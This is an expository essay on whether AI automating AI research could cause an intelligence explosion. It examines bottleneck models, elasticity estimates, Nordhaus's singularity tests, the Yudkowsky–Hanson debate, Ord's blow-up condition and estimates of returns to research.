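He compares the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job takes as long as before, the whole job can't become more than ten times faster, however fast the rest gets. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general limit. Let α (alpha) be the share of research tasks that AI can do, L the number of human researchers, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, with σ below 1. Even with unlimited computing power for the AI systems, research effort can't exceed

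L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is close to zero, the limit is ten times the effort of the people alone, as in Amdahl's law, because they can all concentrate on the remaining tenth. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundred times, because doing more of the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of the others. The limit rises only when AI can do more kinds of task, not when more copies of the same AI are run or when they run faster.

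### Weak links in the wider economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones made a similar argument for the whole economy in 2017. When machines make some goods very cheaply, and those goods are poor substitutes for others, people spend a shrinking share of their income on them. Farming's share of the economy, for example, shrank as machines took over most of the work. Spending moves to whatever remains hard to produce, and progress there determines how fast the whole economy grows. The economist William Baumol had earlier called this a cost disease.

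Under the CES formula, if software accounts for 2 per cent of all costs and σ is 0.5, an infinite supply of software would raise total output by only about 2 per cent. At σ = 0.9, the gain would be 20 per cent.

Charles Jones has since developed the argument under the name of weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. In the working-paper version of the essay, Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

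Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure this with American data. They estimate that the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. A company gains almost nothing when it first automates a task, because it switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The benefit comes later, as the machine improves. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. The data on automation are a weakness, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

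Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with an elasticity well below 1. If automation continues as it has across American business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, but not until about 2060. They describe these figures as preliminary. In their model, weak links delay an explosion for decades, until machines can do all the tasks.

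The date therefore depends heavily on when that happens. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, reports that growth in the fastest scenario rises to 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30 per cent by then.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

If weak links are holding growth back, economic statistics should show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests that could give early warning of an acceleration. He uses "singularity" to mean economic growth above 20 per cent a year, not infinite growth.

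Growth in Nordhaus's model depends on σ, which measures how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. If σ is above 1, producers spend a growing share of their costs on computers and software. Because these improve quickly and help to produce more of themselves, growth keeps rising. If σ is below 1, their share shrinks and growth falls towards the growth rate of the scarce input. In a simulation in the 2017 version of his paper, information capital improves by 10 per cent a year, the workforce stays constant and σ is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

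The 2017 version applies six tests to the American economy:

| Test | Result | What the data showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is σ between labour and capital above 1? | Ambiguous | Close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Negative | It peaked in the 1950s |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Positive | About 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | Negative | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
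| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Positive | A slow rise |
| Are measurement errors hiding fast growth? | Negative | No broad acceleration outside information technology |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The information test implies a wait of more than a century. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and the 2021 article kept this as a tentative conclusion.

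The tests are good evidence that computers had not removed the economy's bottlenecks by about 2015, when the data end. They are much weaker evidence about the following decades, because the two positive results extrapolate trends that predate language models. If Hanson is right that figures for the whole economy give almost no warning of a new growth mode, the tests could stay negative until shortly before an acceleration. They also can't detect a feedback loop within AI research while that industry is still a small part of the economy.

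### Substitution inside AI companies

Whitfill and Wu therefore looked at AI companies directly. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, a period in which computing became far cheaper relative to wages. If companies minimise their costs, the strength of their response reveals σ:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/c)

H is the number of staff, w is the wage and c is the price of computing power. The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power per employee rose strongly as its relative price fell, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. By this measure, labour can easily replace computing power.

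Their other version of the model counts experiments instead of calculations. A technique that works in a small AI model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it close to the scale of the newest models. As those models grow, each test takes more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide a company's research computing by the computing power it uses to train its frontier models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

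They repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data or method | σ, computing power | σ, frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

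Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But changing how they calculate one price lowers the more optimistic estimate to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, though this figure is too imprecise to exclude 1.

Both columns are open to doubt. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the scale of frontier training to the equation wouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate completely. The other column relies on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it to one third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant. It also puts the same series on both sides of the equation, which accounts for part of the close fit.

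The exact fraction would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The staff numbers don't distinguish researchers from other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. With four companies and at most eleven years of data for each, it is also hard to separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed as the industry grew. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

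### Ways around the bottlenecks

Even if computing power is scarce, AI researchers might need less of it. Whitfill and Wu suggest that more labour could go into designing experiments carefully and choosing the most promising ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that researchers could move to approaches that rely less on computing power or need no experiments.

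As Eth and Davidson argue, better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, but this helps less if researchers have to test ideas at the frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes experiments and final training runs more efficient by the same factor. If a company uses the gain to train a more capable model, it can run the same number of frontier experiments as before.

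Small experiments could avoid this problem. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale reliably predicts the result at full scale, a company can run 1,000 times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed gain like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests. If the number of useful tests doubled with every doubling of software efficiency, it would grow as fast as AI labour and the bottleneck would disappear.

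Some evidence suggests that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If that is right, small experiments may miss part of the benefit of a new method.

The limit that human work places on research can rise as AI learns more tasks, which is why fast automation can overcome bottlenecks in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. In the formula for this limit, with σ = 0.5, raising AI's share of research tasks from 90 to 99 per cent raises the limit from 100 to 10,000 times the effort of the people alone. At 100 per cent, human work no longer limits research. In Nordhaus's example of aircraft, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, while going from one to none removes pilots as a constraint.

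Machines have never taken over all the tasks. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* that automation always leaves some tasks that only people can do. Fully automated research would also still be limited by computing power, so companies would have to buy more chips or find ways to learn more from each experiment.

### Measuring substitution when labour is abundant

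Even perfect data on the past might be a poor guide to the effects of automation. Between 2014 and 2024, AI companies had more and more computing power per researcher. Automation would instead give them vastly more labour per unit of computing power. The CES formula assumes that σ is the same in both situations, but the ways to save computing power may run out as more researchers are added. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

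Substitution could also become easier. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ describes how well one task replaces another. Substitution between people and machines is different because companies can also shift more tasks to machines when prices change. A σ measured with a fixed division of tasks would then understate how well AI can replace people, though this need not apply to replacing experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, then compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but AI agents could provide cheaper labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled.

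The answer about doubling both inputs would indicate how much work researchers duplicate. The other two answers would help little in estimating σ. If the inputs have equal weights and researchers don't duplicate work, doubling only the researchers raises progress by 33 per cent at σ = 0.5, 41 per cent at σ = 1 and 46 per cent at σ = 2, and few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times as many researchers, progress would be about 2, 10 or 30 times as fast at those values of σ. No manager has experienced such a change, but an experiment could give some teams a hundred times as many AI agents as others while keeping every team's computing budget for experiments the same.

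## The view that past data cannot settle the equation

Some critics conclude that no curve fitted to past growth can show how AI that improves AI would grow, however long or accurate the record is. People did nearly all research until the 2020s, so the curves that Kremer, Hanson, Roodman and others fitted describe growth without machine researchers. To estimate the effect of AI agents, a statistician needs data in which their number varies, and the historical record contains almost no such variation. A company can create it by giving some teams a hundred times as many agents as others.

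### A term multiplied by zero

Suppose that the growth rate of A is proportional to research effort R, and that people and machines both contribute to it:

R = L + sM

L is human labour, M is machine labour, and s is how much a unit of machine labour contributes compared with a unit of human labour. Solomonoff in effect set s to 1 by counting a machine with the computing power of a brain as one scientist. If better AI leads to more machine labour, sM is the feedback term.

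While M is zero, sM is zero whatever s is, so a model in which machines are useless (s = 0) predicts the same past growth as one in which they are a hundred times as effective as people (s = 100). No statistical method can choose between the two, because both give every observation the same probability. Statisticians call a parameter like s unidentified. The data can still help to estimate the rest of the equation, such as how much harder ideas get to find for human researchers. But even a thousand more years of data with M = 0 would not help to estimate s, which determines what happens when M becomes large. With ten units of machine labour for every unit of human labour, research effort stays the same if s is 0, rises 11-fold if s is 1 and rises 1,001-fold if s is 100.

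A small amount of machine labour barely helps to estimate s. In a hypothetical example, an analyst knows exactly how fast A would grow with people alone, and the true value of s is 1. The analyst has ten yearly observations of growth, each with a random error of 10 per cent. Averaging them reduces the error to 10/√10, or about 3.2 per cent. If M is 1 per cent of L, machines raise growth by only 1 per cent, so the standard error on s is about 3.2, roughly three times its true value.

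| M as a share of L | Standard error on s | 95% range for s, without negative values | Effort when M is ten times L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no limit | any value | any multiple of L |
| 1% | 3.2 | 0 to 7.3 | 1 to 74 times L |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 7 to 15 times L |

If M stayed at 1 per cent of L, the analyst would need about 2,800 years of observations to match the precision of the last row.

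Real analysts have a harder task, because if they have to estimate the human pace from ten earlier years with the same noise, the standard errors rise by about 40 per cent. If researchers duplicate one another's work and λ is 0.5, the standard errors double. If M and L have always grown in step, s cannot be identified even when M is large, because less productive people and more productive machines would give the same total. This makes it hard to learn from the computers that scientists used as tools in the late twentieth century, since the number of computers rose along with the number of scientists.

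Waiting for M to grow also leaves less time to collect data. In Moravec's mixed equation, if people alone would double computing power every two years, the machines' contribution rises from 1 to 20 per cent of the human contribution in about eight years. The singularity is then only five years away, too soon to collect ten yearly observations at that level. Monthly data, or comparisons between teams with different amounts of AI labour, could give an answer sooner, and AI companies have begun to measure how much their systems add to research.

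### Yudkowsky on researchers who improve themselves

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes a related argument without the algebra. He asks how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains when it uses what it has to get better hardware or algorithms. Farming, science and computers all brought large gains, but people could not use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better-designed minds. He argues that because "essentially constant human brain architectures" made all past progress, the record doesn't show what happens when the researcher's own mind also improves.

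Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil about a chart that showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace after a cheap computer had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this treats the trend as more basic than its causes. In his account, each generation of chips requires a certain amount of knowledge and work, and Moore's law reflects how fast human engineers did that work. Faster engineers should finish it sooner. He imagines minds that think a million times as fast as people, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and asks whether they would still need eighteen months to design the next chip.

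Yudkowsky goes further and claims that if difficulty rose smoothly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have made less than exponential progress, contrary to the record. Jones's equation is a counterexample. With a return to research of 0.75, a workforce that grows by 40 per cent a year produces steady growth of 30 per cent a year, but AI systems that depend only on their own improvements make slower and slower progress. The claim holds only if the workforce is fixed or the return is above 1. Yudkowsky argues that the return is above 1 for chips, because computing power has doubled faster than Intel's spending on research and factories, but he has no such evidence for AI software.

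Yudkowsky compares the dispute to one in economics. In the 1970s, policymakers relied on the Phillips curve, an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The Federal Reserve then let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off changed. The economist Robert Lucas concluded that predicting the effect of a new policy requires modelling causes that the policy leaves unchanged. For Yudkowsky, a growth curve that reflects the work of human researchers is like the Phillips curve, and replacing those researchers is like changing the policy.

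The first nuclear reactor gives a physical example of the same difference, though Yudkowsky says he does not mean it as an analogy for AI. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. Each time they moved the rod, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the last move, Fermi predicted that the count would keep climbing, and it doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Someone with only the earlier readings would have expected another plateau. Fermi could predict the climb because he had measured how many further neutrons each neutron produced. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI research.

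### What evolution can add

Since the historical curve is not enough, Yudkowsky looks for other processes that improved minds or computers. His main example is human evolution, in which the brain itself changed. By his rough figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

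One objection is that palaeontologists named these species for other reasons, so the two steps may not be equally large. Yudkowsky replies that brain size, tools and other traces also show no slowdown. He adds that if improvements had become much harder, other species should have almost caught up with the leader. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none is far ahead of the rest, whereas humans are far ahead of chimpanzees.

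Evolution might also have kept up its pace through ever stronger selection for intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably did intensify, but he argues that the mathematics of mutation limits how much this can explain. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction h has a chance of about 2h of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/h generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 768 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to almost 7,700 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had shrunk much further, evolution would nearly have stopped. He allows, however, that if people strongly preferred the cleverest mates, a small gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring.

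The evolution of human intelligence is decent evidence against the extreme view that every further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware or effort, since human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. It is much weaker evidence about AI. It comes from a single lineage, and because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, the record may make intelligence look easier to produce than it is.

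The step from evolution to engineering is also uncertain. Yudkowsky argues that improvements should be easier for engineers than for evolution because engineers can plan ahead. He admits that this doesn't determine the shape of the engineers' curve. Engineers might find the early stages very easy but the later ones only a little easier than evolution did, in which case progress would slow near the human level. He would be astonished by that, since human and chimpanzee brains share most of their structure, but this is a judgement about plausibility.

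The evidence from computing is mixed. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in its rating. But better programs can achieve higher ratings with less computing power. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, while Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers all these cases, and that analysts should stop choosing one historical curve as the model for AI. He proposes that they instead write down many possible relations between effort and improvement, discard those that contradict any of the evidence, and see what the rest predict. He expects this method to answer a few rough yes-or-no questions, and believes the answer to whether there will be a fast explosion is yes.

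If the method were applied to R = L + sM, data with M = 0 would not rule out any value of s. Evidence from brains and chess programs would narrow the range only as far as it applies to AI research. The method's advantage over fitting a single curve is that it shows the remaining uncertainty.

### Hanson's defence of the economic record

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this since late 2008, at first on a shared blog. Hanson replied that reasoning from imagined causes has a poor record. Psychologists have found that people predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall last year's date than if they plan this year's trips. An estimate based on similar past cases is called the outside view, and Hanson bases his for AI on earlier changes in the world's growth rate. He also thinks a new concept should prove useful on familiar problems before anyone relies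 on it for remote ones. Economists have tested their models of growth and innovation on many cases, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" in Yudkowsky's account.

Hanson's general evidence is that most innovation consists of many small gains with an occasional larger one. He says this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, and adds that progress in academic fields is not lumpy when measured by citations. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his view that a sudden explosion would need "quite unusual lumpiness" compared with the history of innovation, including machine learning. Luke Muehlhauser quotes him as also arguing that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly to their performance in 60 years of research.

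These observations bear mainly on whether one project could leap far ahead of everyone else, which Yudkowsky thinks possible and Hanson doubts. They are weaker evidence about the growth rate of the whole field. Many small innovations can add up to an acceleration if they arrive faster and faster, and Hanson expects the world economy to have a doubling time of weeks or months after the next transition. The record of innovation he draws on also comes almost entirely from human researchers, so it can't identify s either.

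Yudkowsky's main complaint about the outside view is that everyone picks different past cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online critic chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", a phrase Hanson quotes in his post *Foom Debate, Again*. The choice can mislead even a careful forecaster. In the AI Impacts conversation, Hanson judged that the AI boom of the time looked no different from the outside than earlier ones, but progress since then has not supported that judgment.

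The online essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that known causes should outweigh trends. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb, which could wreck the world economy within minutes. Nobody would doubt this just because economic change has always taken years. The example is fair, but physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands AI research, and past cases deserve more weight when the mechanism is poorly understood.

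Yudkowsky claimed that Hanson had ignored the most important effects. In one of Hanson's models, the economy grows because companies can copy human-like minds, but the minds never become faster, larger or better designed. Hanson's best reply is that every model has to leave out important factors, and that leaving one out does not mean calling it negligible. Yudkowsky agrees but says that these omissions all make growth look slower than it would be, though he gives no figure for how much slower. He also thinks that Hanson's range for the next doubling time is too precise for the evidence behind it.

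Past accelerations make a future one more believable. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one debater argues that they are reason enough to judge the case for growth of about 20 per cent a year on its merits, without waiting for watertight models. His opponent grants that growth has sometimes accelerated this much, but notes that economists don't usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. History can therefore support a starting probability, but estimating the strength of the feedback requires other evidence.

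### The condition for reaching infinity

Even if analysts knew s exactly, their data would cover only a limited range of A. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that no such range can settle whether growth ends in a singularity. He replaces the power law with a general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. As with the power law, adding up the time that each small gain takes gives the time from A0 to infinity:

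t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to ∞

There is a singularity if this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For the power law, it means that p must exceed 1.

If f(A) = A log A, the integral grows without bound, which is why the double exponential in Moravec's comparison overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. Multiplying f by log(log A) makes growth faster but still produces no singularity. Raising the log(log A) factor to any power above 1 does produce one.

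Suppose researchers have measured f perfectly from A = 1 to A = 1,000. The integral over that range is finite whatever they found, so whether the whole integral is finite depends only on how f behaves above 1,000, where they have no data. This is why Ord says that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one assumes a particular form for f.

The elasticity of f can therefore mislead in both directions. For A log A it is 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 wherever log A is positive. Around A = 22,000 it is 1.1, just as in a power law that does reach infinity. In the other direction, take

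dA/dt = 0.1(A^0.9 + A²/1,000,000)

Starting from A = 1, A takes about 99 years to grow 1,000-fold, and the elasticity stays at about 0.90 throughout. An analyst with only those data would wrongly conclude that growth was slowing for good, because the second term eventually dominates and A becomes infinite in about year 256. Machine research could add such a term, too small to notice during the whole period of measurement.

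Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more optimistic. They use the same integral and propose that companies test for runaway growth by measuring how the speed of improvement rises with capability. Their theorem is sound, but it requires the speed to stay above a power law with an exponent greater than 1 at every level of capability from some point on. A company can only measure the levels its systems have already reached. The test also depends on where the capability scale starts, and they set capability to zero at a chosen reference date. On that scale, a quantity that grows exponentially and has doubled since the reference date has a measured elasticity of 0.5 rather than 1.

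Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time (the time one round of the feedback loop takes) can fall.

### Forecasts that stop short of infinity

Most forecasts don't depend on what happens as A goes to infinity. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, A follows e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite but grows more than 1,300-fold within a year.

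Over a moderate range, the form of the equation often matters less than the starting elasticity. The next table compares three equations that start at A = 1 with an initial growth rate of 10 per cent a year. The double exponential and the power law also share a starting elasticity of 1.1.

| Level of A | Exponential | Double exponential | Power law, p = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | year 69 | year 53 | year 50 |
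| 1 million | year 138 | year 87 | year 75 |
| 1 billion | year 207 | year 112 | year 87 |
| Infinite | never | never | year 100 |

Only the power law reaches infinity in finite time, but it and the double exponential differ by just three years on the date of a 1,000-fold gain. A small error in the elasticity changes that date more. A power law with p = 1.2 reaches 1,000 in year 37, while one with p = 1, the plain exponential, takes until year 69. For forecasting a 1,000-fold gain, measuring the present elasticity therefore matters more than choosing between the two forms. The choice becomes important for a billion-fold gain, and a hidden term like the one in the earlier example could make either forecast wrong if it became dominant within the forecast range.

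Not knowing s makes a far bigger difference to medium-range forecasts. Suppose people alone would take 69 years to achieve a 1,000-fold gain, and ten units of machine labour are then added for each unit of human labour. If the data are consistent with any s from 0 to 7.3, as in the invented example with M at 1 per cent of L, the same gain could take from about 11 months to 69 years.

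## What is known about the return to research effort

Records of human research contain evidence on the return to research, r, but not on how much a unit of machine labour contributes. Even if no other input is scarce, r must exceed 1 for fully automated research to accelerate by itself. For AI, A is again software efficiency.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Let g_R and g_A be the growth rates of research effort and of A. In Jones's equation, growth is steady when the gain from rising effort, λg_R, exactly offsets the loss from ideas getting harder to find, βg_A. It follows that

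r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

An analyst can therefore calculate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β.

When growth isn't steady, g_A itself changes at a percentage rate of λg_R − βg_A. The ratio then differs from r:

g_A/g_R = r − (percentage rate of change of g_A)/(βg_R)

It is too low while progress is speeding up and too high while progress is slowing down.

Suppose r is 1, with λ and β both 0.6, and research effort switches from doubling every year to tripling every year. The ratio immediately drops to 0.63, because progress hasn't yet caught up with the faster growth in effort. It recovers to 0.86 after two years and 0.96 after four. If effort grows by only 5 per cent a year, a similar recovery takes decades. Cunningham and colleagues consider the ratio a reasonable benchmark for AI because algorithms have improved at a fairly steady pace. They don't expect it to hold if AI systems start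 to accelerate research.

### Falling research productivity

Besides computer chips, Bloom, Jones and their co-authors studied industries such as agriculture, and the American economy as a whole. They found that research productivity, which they measured as the growth rate of A divided by the number of researchers, had fallen. This fall implies that β is above 0, but it doesn't imply that r is below 1. For chips, the 18-fold rise in researchers is just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times. The return to research was therefore about 5, even though each researcher contributed far less to the growth rate at the end than at the beginning.

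For the American economy as a whole, r is much lower. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the data of Bloom and his co-authors for 1948 to 2014. Total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain, rose by 1.41 per cent a year, while research effort rose by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors estimated 0.32 using a slightly different method that assumes λ = 1.

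Erdil and his co-authors, all at the research institute Epoch AI, then fitted Jones's equation with random shocks. They estimated r at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, after excluding results in which more research slowed progress. They couldn't estimate the two exponents separately with much precision. They put β at 5.4, with a standard error of 2.5, and λ at 1.3, with a standard error of 0.8. Research effort and productivity had risen together so closely that 67 yearly figures gave only about as much information about the exponents as three independent ones would.

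The data couldn't even rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes it had an effect must have reasons other than these data. There are good reasons to believe it, since someone has to develop new products and methods. But the number of researchers may be a poor measure of the effort that mattered, in which case 0.25 is not the return to that effort.

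### Estimates for software

Computer chess provides better data, because researchers can measure progress often and research effort has both risen and fallen. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared computer network. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day to measure research effort and calculated efficiency from 255 measurements of playing strength between 2013 and 2024. The fitted r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably below 1 but could be slightly above.

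Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 55 per cent a year, by that of the number of tests, 23 per cent a year, would have given the opposite answer, a ratio of 2.4. That ratio is far too high because growth wasn't steady. With the fitted exponents, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, the growth rate of efficiency would be falling by about 17 per cent a year. The fitted value could also be biased, because volunteers and developers may run more tests when they see promising ideas. The estimated effect of testing would then include some of the progress that those ideas would have brought anyway.

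For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
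| Solving logic problems, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic problems excludes values below 1. The rate of progress for that field is a rough estimate, which Erdil and colleagues derived from the two-year doubling time of Moore's law and a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

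Counting authors adds another uncertainty. In computer vision, an r of about 1.45 and an efficiency doubling time of 9 months imply that the number of authors doubled every 13 months. If the number of people doing the important work doubled every 8 months instead, r would be 0.9. In a young field, a narrow group often grows faster than a broad one because it starts smaller. Each field has only one measured rate of progress, which isn't enough to determine which group to count or whether Jones's equation fits at all.

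### From computer vision to AI research

Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, base their view that r probably exceeds 1 mainly on the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They add that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggests a value at least as high for language models. They also point out that the computer vision figure describes how efficiently developers can train a system, while the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run depends on how efficiently a trained system runs.

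Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to convert 1.4 into a figure for fully automated AI research with fixed computing power:

| Step | r after this step |
| --- | --- |
| Start from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the extra capability that more efficient training provides | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main stage of training | 4 |
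| Hold computing power for experiments fixed | 3 |
| Remove the easy gains that come with each larger scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for lower returns as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The factors that raise r and the factors that lower it nearly cancel, so the result depends heavily on each one. To calculate the second row, Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the efficiency of training is worth two doublings of AI labour. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, and 2.5 gives about 1.5.

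Davidson and Houlden put the plausible range for r at 0.4 to 3.6, which is their median divided and multiplied by three. This gives a probability of about 58 per cent that r exceeds 1. The percentage reflects their judgement about a chain of rough estimates, not a statistical test.

### How fast AI algorithms improve

The more direct approach is to divide the growth rate of AI software by the growth rate of AI research effort, but researchers disagree about both rates. Algorithmic progress is hard to observe, so they usually estimate it as the improvement in AI models that growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) doesn't explain.

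Cunningham and colleagues compare four estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It finds that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also covers pretraining, but finds that the pace depends on scale, with efficiency rising 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models.

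The other two estimates cover all of model development, including the training that follows pretraining. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate progress at 3.5-fold a year in *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns*, while Anson Ho (2026) estimates 10-fold in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Both figures include the later training, so leaving it out can't explain the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the training compute of models released since 2024 are uncertain, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute.

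When growth is this fast, g_A and g_R must be logarithms of the yearly multiples. If efficiency rises 1.5-fold a year while effort triples, r is ln 1.5 divided by ln 3, or 0.37.

| Yearly progress in algorithms | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5x (pretraining, small models) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5x (pretraining, frontier models) | 1.3 | 0.83 |
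| 3x (pretraining, earlier estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5x (whole process) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10x (whole process) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

If effort triples each year, the published estimates of progress imply values of r from 0.37 to 2.1. Forethought reports a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months for the doubling time of training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. With tripling effort, this corresponds to values of r between 0.5 and 1.5, so even one estimate can span the threshold.

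The dependence on scale matters most for an explosion on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough training compute to use them. In that case, capabilities would eventually stagnate if computing power stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. Even the estimate of 2.5x a year would then be too high for software progress on a fixed set of chips.

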